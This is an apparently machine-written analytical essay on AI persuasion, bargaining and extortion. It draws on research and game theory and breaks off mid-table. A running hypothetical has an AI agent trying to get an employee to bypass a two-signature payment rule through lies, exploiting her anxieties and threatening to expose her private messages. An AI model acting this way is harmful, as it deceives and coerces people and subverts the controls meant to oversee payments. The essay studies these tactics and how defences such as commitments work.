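# Can AI Persuasion and Bargaining Reliably Overcome Human Resistance?

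## What it would mean for an AI to defeat human resistance

AI persuasion is using artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do through conversation. Most systems that do this today are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and reply in ordinary language. In AI bargaining, the system trades offers with a person, with or without also arguing. Both now matter in practice because companies run LLMs as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and send messages on someone's behalf. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, AI moved opinions further than elite competitive debaters did and drew more charitable giving than professional fundraisers.

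To overcome a person's resistance, an AI would have to predict what that person will do and use the prediction to get them to comply when they want to refuse. A system could be very good at the first task and still fail at the second. For example, it could know for certain that someone will refuse a request and have no way to change their answer.

### One favour and several ways to ask for it

Suppose an AI agent in a firm's purchasing department asks Ruth, who works in accounts, to release a payment to a supplier before the second signature has come in. Ruth doesn't want to, because she would have to answer for breaking the rule.

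The agent can send Ruth the contract, point to the clause on late fees and explain that the supplier will halt deliveries on Monday. She can open the contract and check. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. Felix Simon, who studies the societal effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), where manipulation skips that process by deceiving people. The term also covers exploiting a weakness. Either way, the person can't properly weigh what they are reading. The agent would manipulate Ruth if it falsely told her that her manager had approved the payment. It would also manipulate her if it noticed how much she dreads looking obstructive and pressed on that until she stopped thinking about the signature.

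The agent can coerce Ruth without lying, by threatening to make her worse off if she refuses. For example, it might threaten to forward her manager some unkind things she wrote about him in March. Bargaining also attaches consequences to her answer, but an offer leaves her no worse off if she declines. The agent might offer to do her month-end reconciliation in return for the payment. Ruth's reservation value is the worst deal she would still accept, perhaps the reconciliation plus a written note that purchasing takes the blame. If the agent won't offer that much, the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called an impasse.

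Ruth complies if she releases the payment, even if she still believes it is wrong. She may also come to agree entirely that the supplier needs the money but refuse to release it because it would break a rule. A study of changed opinions therefore doesn't measure compliance, which is the agent's goal. Resistance is anything she does to avoid complying, such as arguing back, leaving the message unread, saying no, going home, or reporting the exchange to the security team. Arguing back suits the agent best because it keeps her in the conversation.

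Real messages can mix these things, for example by putting a true contract clause next to an invented deadline. The definition of persuasion assumes that Ruth could spot the difference if she looked. That assumption is doubtful, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone can therefore feel that she is weighing reasons while the system is giving her false ones.

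### Group averages and one person's answer

Experimenters measure persuasion by randomly assigning people either to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which gets something neutral, such as a chat about an unrelated topic. Afterwards, both groups rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 45 and the other group 55, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). Without a control group, experimenters would also attribute to the persuader any changes in opinion that had other causes.

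The same correction applies to compliance. Suppose 30 in 100 employees would release the payment after a plain automated reminder, and 45 in 100 would release it after a conversation with the agent. The agent's effect, compared with the reminder, is 15 percentage points rather than 45.

The same average can also come from very different patterns. An average shift of ten points might mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and nobody else moved. Ruth's prospects differ a good deal between these two cases.

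This is why an aggregate prediction, a forecast of how a group will respond on average, is much weaker than an individual prediction, a forecast of what one particular person will do. If an agent knows only that 48 of every 100 employees in Ruth's position give in, its best guess is that each will refuse, and it will be wrong 48 times in 100, barely better than tossing a coin. To improve on that, it needs information that distinguishes Ruth from the other 99. To exploit the forecast, it must also estimate how she would answer each message it could send, so that it can choose one that works, if there is one.

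### What "reliably" could mean

The 48% figure, used here only as an illustration, comes from online studies of volunteers by Hackenburg and colleagues. Among people who at first opposed the policy stance under discussion, 48% supported it after talking with the AI being tested. That is a raw share, with no control-group rate subtracted, and it measures changed opinions rather than how many accountants will break a payment rule.

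Suppose anyway that the agent has a 48% chance of success with each of five employees, and that their answers are independent, so one answer gives no information about the others. The agent's overall chance of success then depends on what it needs.

| What the agent needs | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, and nobody else | 0.48 | 48% |
| At least one of the five | 1 − 0.52⁵ | about 96% |
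| Every one of the five | 0.48⁵ | about 2.5% |

The persuader is equally skilled in all three rows, and the firm's rules determine which row applies. A mediocre persuader will nearly always succeed if any of five people can release a payment alone, but will nearly always fail if all five must sign. For a 95% chance of persuading at least one of the five, the agent needs only about a 45% chance with each person, compared with about 99% for the same chance of persuading them all.

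Independence is a strong assumption, especially for colleagues, who share a manager, the same training and probably a chat channel. If all five would answer identically, every row of the table becomes 48%. If Ruth warns the others after the first message, their individual rates drop. Without any assumption about how the answers are correlated, a 48% rate for each person allows any rate from 48% to 100% for "at least one" and from zero to 48% for "every one".

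The second row also can't be read as the result of asking Ruth five times, because a 48% rate could mean either that everyone wavers or that 48 people in 100 always give in and the other 52 never do. If Ruth is one of the 52, the fifth attempt will fail like the first.

### Who expects what

People expected machines to become extraordinary persuaders before there was evidence on the question. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text-chat role-plays and reported talking his human "gatekeepers" into releasing him, but he did not publish the transcripts, so these AI-box games prove little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in October 2023, when he wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

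"Superhuman" persuasion can mean persuading better than any human or being able to persuade more or less anyone, and people confuse the two. Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, defend the first claim for text conversation and have serious evidence for it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. In their own results, the AI won over 48% of its opponents, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. That is a large lead, but the AI still failed to persuade more than half of its opponents.

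When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought OpenAI was treating the danger as mundane and reversible, and he did not expect the danger to stay that way.

Simon accepts the laboratory results but doubts that they will carry over to the world outside. He argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI for good purposes as well as bad ones. Distrust might also limit it, if people learn to dismiss arguments that they recognise as machine-made. Hackenburg and colleagues raise that possibility but call the evidence for it weak so far, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less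 persuasive.

So the two camps disagree less about the experiments than about how far their results apply outside them. Both camps also write mostly about populations, such as voters, donors and audiences. Ruth's case doesn't fully support either side. Scarce attention hardly protects her, because reading messages from purchasing is part of her job. But her existing view that the payment needs a second signature does protect her, as does being able to phone her manager and ask.

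### How Google and OpenAI classify the risk

AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they watch for. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, lists harmful manipulation as one of three domains of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets a single "critical capability level" for manipulation, a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches this level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, to the point that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, introduced the level in September 2025, and Google still marks it as exploratory. The company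 recommends relatively light security for such a model, arguing that the harm would arrive slowly and that society has workable defences.

Laboratory studies have also begun to measure efficacy, whether manipulation works, separately from propensity, how readily a model resorts to it. Google DeepMind (2026) makes this distinction and randomly assigns participants to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without those instructions. The distinction is useful for a case like Ruth's because an agent that often tries to manipulate but seldom succeeds calls for a different remedy from one that rarely tries but usually succeeds.

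OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first, beta version of the framework had listed it as one of four tracked risk categories, and according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already risen to "medium" on that scale. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told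 Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

The subject returned in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as the main examples. OpenAI describes tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks but sets none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, although in August the company promised to develop that framework further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

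Ruth's case would not fit neatly into the categories in these documents. One improper payment is far too small to count under any of them; OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But its definition of "loss of control", a separate category from manipulation, includes autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion if a human did it, and the agent's threat about the March messages comes close to that. Tricking an employee into helping with a larger attack is a form of social engineering, the deception of people to get past security. OpenAI mentions successful social engineering under a third category, "long-range autonomy", which it researches but does not yet track.

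OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, comes closest to addressing the question of foresight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a revision of 29 October 2026 that makes human agency one of five core values. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. That passage concerns the agent's user, whereas Ruth is only the person the agent is trying to influence. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

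## What bargaining theory says a good predictor gains

If the purchasing agent knew Ruth's reservation value, it could offer her exactly that. The ultimatum game is the simplest way to work out what this knowledge is worth. One player, the proposer, makes a single offer of how to split a sum of 1. The other player, the responder, accepts or refuses it, and if she refuses, both get nothing.

A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, because refusing would leave her with nothing. Most people have a higher minimum. A person whose minimum is m accepts an offer x if x is at least m and refuses anything lower.

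### What it is worth to know someone's minimum

A proposer that doesn't know a responder's minimum, m, may still know how m varies from person to person. F(x) is the share of people whose minimum is x or less, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen responder accepts x. The proposer keeps 1 − x if the responder accepts, so it earns (1 − x)F(x) on average and should pick the x that maximizes this. Raising the offer makes acceptance more likely but leaves the proposer less.

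Suppose m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Then F(x) is 2x for offers up to 0.5. An offer of 0.25 is accepted half the time and earns 0.375 on average, while an offer of 0.4 is accepted 80% of the time and earns 0.48. Average earnings keep rising up to an offer of 0.5, which everyone accepts, and higher offers only reduce them. So without a forecast, the proposer does best by offering an even split and earning 0.5.

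A proposer that knows m, the smallest share the responder will accept, offers m and keeps 1 − m. Since m averages 0.25, the proposer earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 from an even split. Everyone already accepted the even split, so perfect prediction does not raise the acceptance rate, and the additional 0.25 comes entirely out of the responders' share.

The result changes if minimums range from 0 to 1. The best offer without a forecast is still 0.5, but now half of the responders refuse it and the proposer earns only 0.25 on average. If the proposer knows each person's m, everybody accepts and the average rises to 0.5. The proposer wins over the people who would have refused by paying each of them more than half. The forecast identifies who needs the larger offer but doesn't lower anyone's minimum. If someone would refuse even the whole sum, a forecast only saves the proposer from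 making an offer.

### When the forecast is slightly wrong

Suppose again that minimums range from 0 to 0.5, and that the proposer's forecast of m is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Even with this fairly good forecast, a proposer who simply offers the predicted value does worse than one with no forecast.

Half the time the forecast is too low, so the responder refuses and the proposer gets nothing. The other half, it is too high by 0.05 on average, so the proposer keeps 1 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.70. The proposer's average over both cases is 0.35.

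| What the proposer knows | What it offers | Offers accepted | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how m varies | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| m exactly | m | 100% | 0.75 |
| m to within 0.1 | The forecast | 50% | 0.35 |
| m to within 0.1 | The forecast plus 0.1 | 100% | 0.65 |

A proposer loses much more by offering too little than by offering too much. If it offers 0.05 too much, it loses 0.05, but if it offers even 0.001 too little, it loses the whole deal, which was worth 0.75 to it on average. Better forecasting therefore hardly helps a proposer that always offers exactly the predicted amount. As the forecast error shrinks towards zero, its earnings rise only from 0.35 to 0.375, because a forecast that is equally likely to be too high or too low will still be too low half the time.

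The proposer can prevent refusals by adding a safety margin of 0.1 to every offer. This covers the largest possible error, so everyone accepts and the proposer earns 0.65. With half that margin, a quarter of the responders still refuse, and average earnings are about 0.51, hardly better than with no forecast. A full margin reduces the proposer's earnings by the largest error it covers. With errors of up to 0.25 in either direction, the proposer would therefore earn 0.5, the same as by offering everyone an even split.

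A score for predictive accuracy that treats high and low misses alike would hide most of this. A bargainer needs to know how often the forecast falls short and by how much. The example also favors the forecaster because it limits the size of its errors. If a system is occasionally wrong by a lot, no margin worth offering will cover every case, and some deals will fail.

### Taking turns

Most bargaining allows a counteroffer. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the other player accepts or refuses each proposal. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, a set of lecture notes, also credits earlier work by Ståhl. Delay has to leave the players worse off, or they could go on refusing for ever. Rubinstein looked for a perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each player does the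 best they can at every point in the game, including points they never reach. He proved that when each round reduces both players' payoffs by a fixed amount, and the first proposer loses less per round, the only perfect equilibrium division gives the first proposer the whole pie.

A common alternative is to reduce the value of delayed points by a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a point keeps if it arrives one round later. Suppose the first player's factor is 0.6 and the second player's is 0.4, so the first is more patient. Each proposer offers the other player exactly what that player would gain by waiting. If the first player keeps a share x when proposing and the second keeps a share y, then x = 1 − 0.4y and y = 1 − 0.6x. The solution is x ≈ 0.79, so the first player offers about 0.21 and the second accepts at once.

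In this theory, both players are perfect predictors. Each knows the other's discount factor and can work out every later move, so foresight gives neither an edge. The more patient player has an advantage, and so does the player who makes the first offer. Real negotiators usually know less. *An Experimental Study of Buyer-seller Negotiation with One-sided Incomplete Information*, by Rapoport, Erev and Zwick, examines a seller and a buyer who bargain over the price of a single good for several periods, while one of them lacks information about the other. In a negotiation like that, a refusal suggests that the other side's minimum is higher than the offer. But it also delays any deal, which makes the deal worth less to the proposer.

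A version with a deadline is easier to solve and to run in a laboratory. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a three-stage game over 100 points with the same discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4. The first player proposes at stages 1 and 3, and the second proposes at stage 2. If the responder refuses the last offer, both get zero. The way to solve it is backward induction, which means starting at the end and working back:

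1. At stage 3 a refusal leaves both with nothing, so a second player who cares only about points will accept next to nothing. The first player can expect to keep all 100.
2. At stage 2 the first player can get those 100 points by waiting one stage, which makes them worth 60 now. The second player therefore has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
3. At stage 1 the second player can get 40 points by waiting one stage. With a discount factor of 0.4 they are worth 16 now, so the first player offers 16 and keeps 84.

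### Why people refuse 16

Hardly anyone makes this offer. Fu and colleagues recorded 390 opening offers by people across three conditions, two of which had an AI opponent. One offer was for 16 points and one was lower. When both players were human, the average opening offer was 41.7 points.

Economists have known about this gap for decades. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that perfect equilibrium had little predictive power assuming bargainers care only about their monetary payoffs. Going first helped, regardless of what the equilibrium implied. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Supplementary information for Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, report a replication with students in Oslo and Copenhagen. The table compares their averages with the opening offers that backward induction gives. Each row covers 250 games.

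| Game | Opening offer in theory | Average opening offer | Opening offers refused | Counteroffers worse than the refused offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 16 | 43.4 | 13% | 31 of 32 |
| Two stages, factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 40 | 42.3 | 12% | 23 of 30 |
| Two stages, factors 0.6 and 0.6 | 60 | 45.4 | 23% | 28 of 57 |

In theory, adding a third stage should cut the opening offer from 40 to 16, but the actual offer rose by about one point. Experience made little difference. In the three-stage game, the average offer fell from 46.9 in the first of ten games to 42.2 in the last, and Ochs and Roth had seen a similar drop, from 46.8 to 43.9.

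The last column is the best evidence about motives. Suppose a player refuses 35 points and then proposes to keep 60 at the next stage. Her discount factor makes those 60 points worth only 24, so she has turned down 35 points to ask for 24. Nobody who only wanted points would do that. Such counteroffers are almost unavoidable for anyone who refuses a middling offer, since she would have to keep 88 of the 100 points to do better than 35. They are rarer in the last row partly because the second player's points lose less value with delay. Some players may also have got the arithmetic wrong. But Fu and colleagues found the same pattern between human players: 11 of the 15 people who refused an opening offer made counteroffers worth less to them than what they had turned down.

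Ochs and Roth concluded that their bargainers valued something besides money, and they found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. The usual explanation is fairness. Someone who refuses an offer of 16 points punishes the proposer, who loses 84, or more than five points for each one she gives up. If she refuses 43, the proposer loses only about 1.3 points for each of hers. Fairness may not be the only cause. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which the two players again had unequal discount factors, found that learning and rational calculation also mattered, and that a bias towards refusing unequal offers was needed to explain the size of the deviations.

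For a predictor, then, 16 is simply a bad forecast of m. It describes a person who cares only about points, and it errs on the low side, which is the expensive one. The offers that people actually made look shrewder by comparison. In the three-stage replication, an average offer of 43.4 with 87% acceptance brought the proposer roughly 49 points at the first stage. Ignoring anything the later stages might bring, an offer of 16 would have to succeed about 59% of the time to match that. These experiments can't show whether it would, because almost nobody tried it. But a system that had learned how much unfairness a particular person puts up with could shave its offers down to that level. (If she could bind herself in advance to refuse anything below 40, it would have to pay her 40.)

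### Telling Ruth what she will do

So far the responder has not known that anyone was predicting her choice. Suppose the agent offers Ruth, the responder in an ultimatum game, 30 of 100 points and adds, "You will accept 30." Can she always prove the prediction wrong?

Ruth can defy a forecast she has heard if she wants to badly enough. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called a person "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose Ruth's minimum is normally 25 and she hears a forecast that she will accept 30. Accepting would leave her only 5 points better off than refusing, so she will refuse if spoiling the forecast is worth more than 5 points to her. If it is worth 2, she will accept, as forecast.

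This makes it risky to offer people the least they would accept. If the agent offers Ruth exactly 25, she loses nothing by refusing, so even a slight pleasure in defying it will make her refuse. If defiance is worth 10 points to her, announcing the prediction in effect raises her minimum from 25 to 35. An agent that knew this could offer 36 and correctly tell her that she would accept.

Someone who defies a forecast may still do what the forecaster wants. If the agent knows that Ruth is contrary, it can offer her 30 and tell her that she will never accept. She accepts to prove the agent wrong, and the agent gets its deal.

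Scriven's larger claim was about forecasts that nobody announces. He imagined a chooser who wants to falsify the prediction, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that she would pick a certain option, she would work that out and pick something else, making the prediction false. The information must therefore contain a mistake or imply no prediction at all. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows. He also noted that a chooser who can't reconstruct the forecast can still choose at random. With two options, the predictor will then be right only half the time. For Ruth that means tossing a coin over the offer, and she loses the 30 points whenever the toss leads her to refuse.

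Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, accepted that someone who hears a forecast can falsify it, but found that Scriven's argument also assumes, without saying so, that both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including whatever she calculates about the predictor, and she has to reproduce all of the predictor's work. How much calculation each side needs therefore depends on how much the other can do, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both. If the predictor finishes and the chooser doesn't, she can't find out the forecast, so the forecast succeeds. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess what she will do.

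Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish their calculations. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and each might wait forever for the other to stop. They concluded, more modestly than Scriven, that for any chooser there could be a predictor able to outcalculate her, and for any predictor there could be a chooser able to escape it.

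Now suppose the agent works out that Ruth will accept 30 and doesn't tell her. To defeat it by Scriven's method, she would need the agent's information about her and enough computing power to repeat its analysis before she answers. An ordinary employee has neither. But the offer itself may reveal the forecast. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer that the insurance agent expects another accident, and may prove him wrong by driving more carefully. An unusually precise or stingy offer could alert Ruth in the same way. Scriven suggested that a predictor with secret information should save it for a very large gain, because using it sacrifices later success.

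### Forecasts that survive being announced

Some public forecasts can take people's reactions into account and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon, writing about election polls in the same year, worked out when this is possible. Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises the reasoning in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the announced forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in the outcome, and bounded, meaning that outcomes stay within fixed limits.

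Suppose a company offers thousands of small suppliers 30 points each, and 60% would accept if they heard no forecast. The company then publishes a forecast that P% will accept. Some suppliers are annoyed at being taken for granted, so the percentage who accept falls to 60 − 0.4P. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because only 36% would then accept, but a forecast of 43% would be about right.

Finding that number is hard because the company has to know the whole reaction function, including how far suppliers believe its announcements, and Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never learn this. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies an economy with uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Scriven's objection to Simon was that reactions can jump. Suppose 55% of voters favour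 a candidate, but ten points' worth of them switch sides as soon as a poll shows her winning. A forecast that she will win gives her 45% of the vote, and a forecast that she will lose gives her 55%, so no forecast comes true.

People can also react in the opposite way. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. In a group of trackers, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it, even when no correct private forecast was possible. If Ruth were a tracker, hearing that most of her colleagues accept 30 would make her more likely to accept it herself, whether or not the claim was true when the agent made it.

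It is harder to announce a correct forecast about Ruth alone, because she can only accept or refuse. If she is contrary enough, "you will accept 30" makes her refuse and "you will refuse 30" makes her accept, so neither forecast can come true. Stating the forecast as a probability helps a little. Scriven thought that a contrary person could falsify probability forecasts too, for example by accepting 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. But under that rule a 50% forecast would be correct, so she would need a different rule to falsify it.

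The agent could also forecast Ruth's minimum, which can take any value. Suppose a low figure offends her, so that if the agent says her minimum is P, her minimum becomes 50 − P/2. If the agent announces 30, her minimum becomes 35 and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 33⅓, her minimum becomes 33⅓, so the forecast is still true after she hears it. But the agent then has to give her about 8 points more than if it had kept quiet and offered 25.

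## How refusal and the threat of exposure change the calculation

So far, being easy to predict has mostly cost Ruth money, but it can also help her. If the agent foresees that she will refuse anything below 40, and nothing it does can change that, it has to offer her at least 40 or go without a deal.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Its second chapter, a reprint of Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, discusses how people can constrain an opponent by binding themselves. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he won't pay it. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, he will sell at that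 price.

Schelling called such a step a commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action so that the other side must take it as given. The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose the payment software at Ruth's firm won't release money until two people have signed. An argument that this protects her from the agent's threats has three premises:

1. Ruth's refusal is settled before the agent approaches her.
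2. The agent can see that it is settled.
3. Carrying out the threat would cost the agent something.

If all three are true, threatening Ruth can't get the payment released. If the agent threatened her anyway, it would have to accept the downsides of punishing her or back down and lose credibility. An agent that weighs these outcomes will leave her alone.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His evidence is experience rather than a controlled test, and he admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately. The logic is sound if the premises hold, but each of them can fail.

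### Resolutions that people can break

People often break their resolutions, so if Ruth has only promised herself that she will refuse, the agent may reasonably expect that enough pressure will change her mind.

Many of Schelling's examples avoid this problem by removing the person's power to give in, so resisting a threat takes no willpower. A police officer writes a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, so any threat from the driver comes too late. Banks put time locks on their vaults. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a course grade once they had recorded it, so a student had nothing to gain by threatening them.

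The economist Robert Frank offered a different reply in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), arguing that emotions can commit people to actions that aren't in their narrow self-interest. A person who flies into a rage when robbed may pursue the thief even if what she lost isn't worth the pursuit. Thieves who know this about her will look for someone else to rob. The bargainers who turned down an unfair offer and then asked for even less fit Frank's account well.

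Anger can do this, but other emotions make people give in. Ruth dreads looking obstructive, and an agent with this information may never make her angry. Frank's reply therefore works better against an openly unfair demand than against a friendly one.

A persuasive opponent can also argue someone out of a commitment. Schelling used the word "casuistry" for showing someone that she isn't really committed, or that her commitment doesn't cover the present case. If Ruth's rule is to be careful with unusual payments, the agent can argue that this payment is ordinary. A rule that every payment needs two signatures leaves the agent much less to argue about.

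Even a formal commitment may be reversible. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from his bet. The third party might well accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments simply move the negotiation to somebody else. At Ruth's firm, it would move to whoever can override the payment software.

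### What the other side can see

If the agent doesn't know that Ruth can't release the payment, it may threaten her anyway. She will have to refuse, and she may still be punished. Schelling stressed that people have to show their obstinacy before the other side commits itself to a threat, and wrote that it does no good to be "out of town" when the messenger arrives.

People who truly won't give in don't have to prove it to a system that predicts people well, while bluffing becomes harder. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and a good predictor would widen the gap between them. Better prediction can therefore reduce the number of threats that stubborn people receive.

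This protection depends on the agent consulting its forecast of who would refuse. Someone who sends the same threat to a thousand people may never check. The protection may also fail if the forecast is inaccurate, because the agent may mistake someone who would firmly refuse for someone who is wavering.

### Who commits first

The agent can bind itself too. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller each know the worst price the other would accept, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, both may commit to incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and the sale fails even though both wanted it.

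People who study bargaining between AI systems call this problem a commitment race. Each side has a reason to commit early, possibly before it knows enough to choose a sensible position.

To see how costly the race is, suppose the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to the seller. The buyer can commit to paying at most $16,000, and the seller can commit to taking at least $19,000. If both stay flexible, they settle on $17,500.

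| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays flexible | Each gains $2,500 | Buyer gains $1,000, seller $4,000 |
| Buyer commits | Buyer gains $4,000, seller $1,000 | No sale, no gain |

If neither the buyer nor the seller can see whether the other has committed, each does better by committing whenever the chance that the other has committed is below 60%. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 60% of the time and 36% of sales fail. Each then gains $1,600 on average, compared with $2,500 if neither could commit.

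It isn't clear whether a person or an AI system would win such a race. Schelling thought that people and nations had no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Software might come closer to having one. Schelling noted that negotiators are in a stronger position if their instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. A purchasing program's fixed price limit could be hard to change, but Ruth probably can't inspect the code to confirm it, and a program can state a false limit.

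Ruth's employer, however, can introduce the two-signature rule years before any agent contacts her. An organisation can usually commit first against demands it foresees. It has no head start against a demand nobody expected, and the faster side may then have an advantage.

Committing first also matters because two commitments can conflict. If Ruth can't comply and the agent has already bound itself to punish a refusal, both get hurt. Schelling thought the fear of this outcome would discourage people from making commitments.

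### Threats that cost almost nothing

The remaining premise is that carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a threat as something that would leave the extorter worse off if carried out than if the extorter had backed down or had never made it.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can destroy all of Bob's money by pressing a button, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

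Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 if he gives in and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is profitable on average only if the chance that he gives in is above one in three. If Alice can see that Bob can't pay, she has no reason to threaten him.

If pressing the button costs Alice only $5, the threat pays when Bob has more than about a 0.5% chance of giving in. Even a good forecast that he will refuse may not deter her. If such forecasts are right 95% of the time, threatening the people she expects to refuse still pays as long as pressing the button costs less than about $53.

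Alice might also be free to back down. She would then lose only some credibility if the threat failed, so she may as well try it. But Bob has more reason to doubt a threat that she can abandon.

An AI system could carry out many threats with little effort. For example, an agent that threatens to expose Ruth could easily forward her messages from March. A firm refusal therefore gives her limited protection unless the threat has some other downside for the agent, such as the consequences it would face if she reported the threat.

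### When a victim gives in

Alice's calculation depends on what Bob will do, and Bob has to work out whether she means her threat. The economist Daniel Ellsberg lectured on this problem in 1959, and his *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes a game in which a victim can comply or resist, and a threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. Threats tend to be implausible because punishing someone leaves the threatener worse off. Ellsberg listed four ways to make them more believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit if one doesn't follow through, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

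Another lecture from the same series, Ellsberg (1960), *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, works out when a country that fears a nuclear attack would prefer to strike first. The country is indifferent between striking and waiting at a certain probability of attack, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". The same calculation shows when a blackmail victim would comply.

Let R be the value to the victim of refusing if the threatener does nothing, C the value of complying, and P the value of refusing if the threatener carries out the punishment. If the victim thinks the chance of punishment is r, refusing is worth (1 − r)R + rP on average. As long as punishment is worse than being left alone, complying is better when

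r > (R − C) / (R − P).

Bob ends up with $10,000 if he refuses and Alice does nothing, $9,000 if he pays, and nothing if he refuses and she presses the button. He should therefore pay if he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press it (1,000/10,000), a threshold called his critical risk. If he thinks the chance is 30%, he would pay up to $3,000, so Alice would gain from knowing his estimate.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three rough conditions under which extortion works well, and Alice's threat meets all of them. She can gain more than she can lose. Refusing to pay saves Bob only $1,000 if she is bluffing, but leaves him $9,000 worse off than paying if she isn't. Pressing the button would also hurt him much more than her.

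Now suppose that releasing the payment would cost Ruth 20, because she would have to answer for it, and that having her manager read the March messages would cost her 50. Her critical risk is 20/50, or 40%. Several things can change it:

| Ruth's situation | Cost of complying | Cost of punishment | Critical risk |
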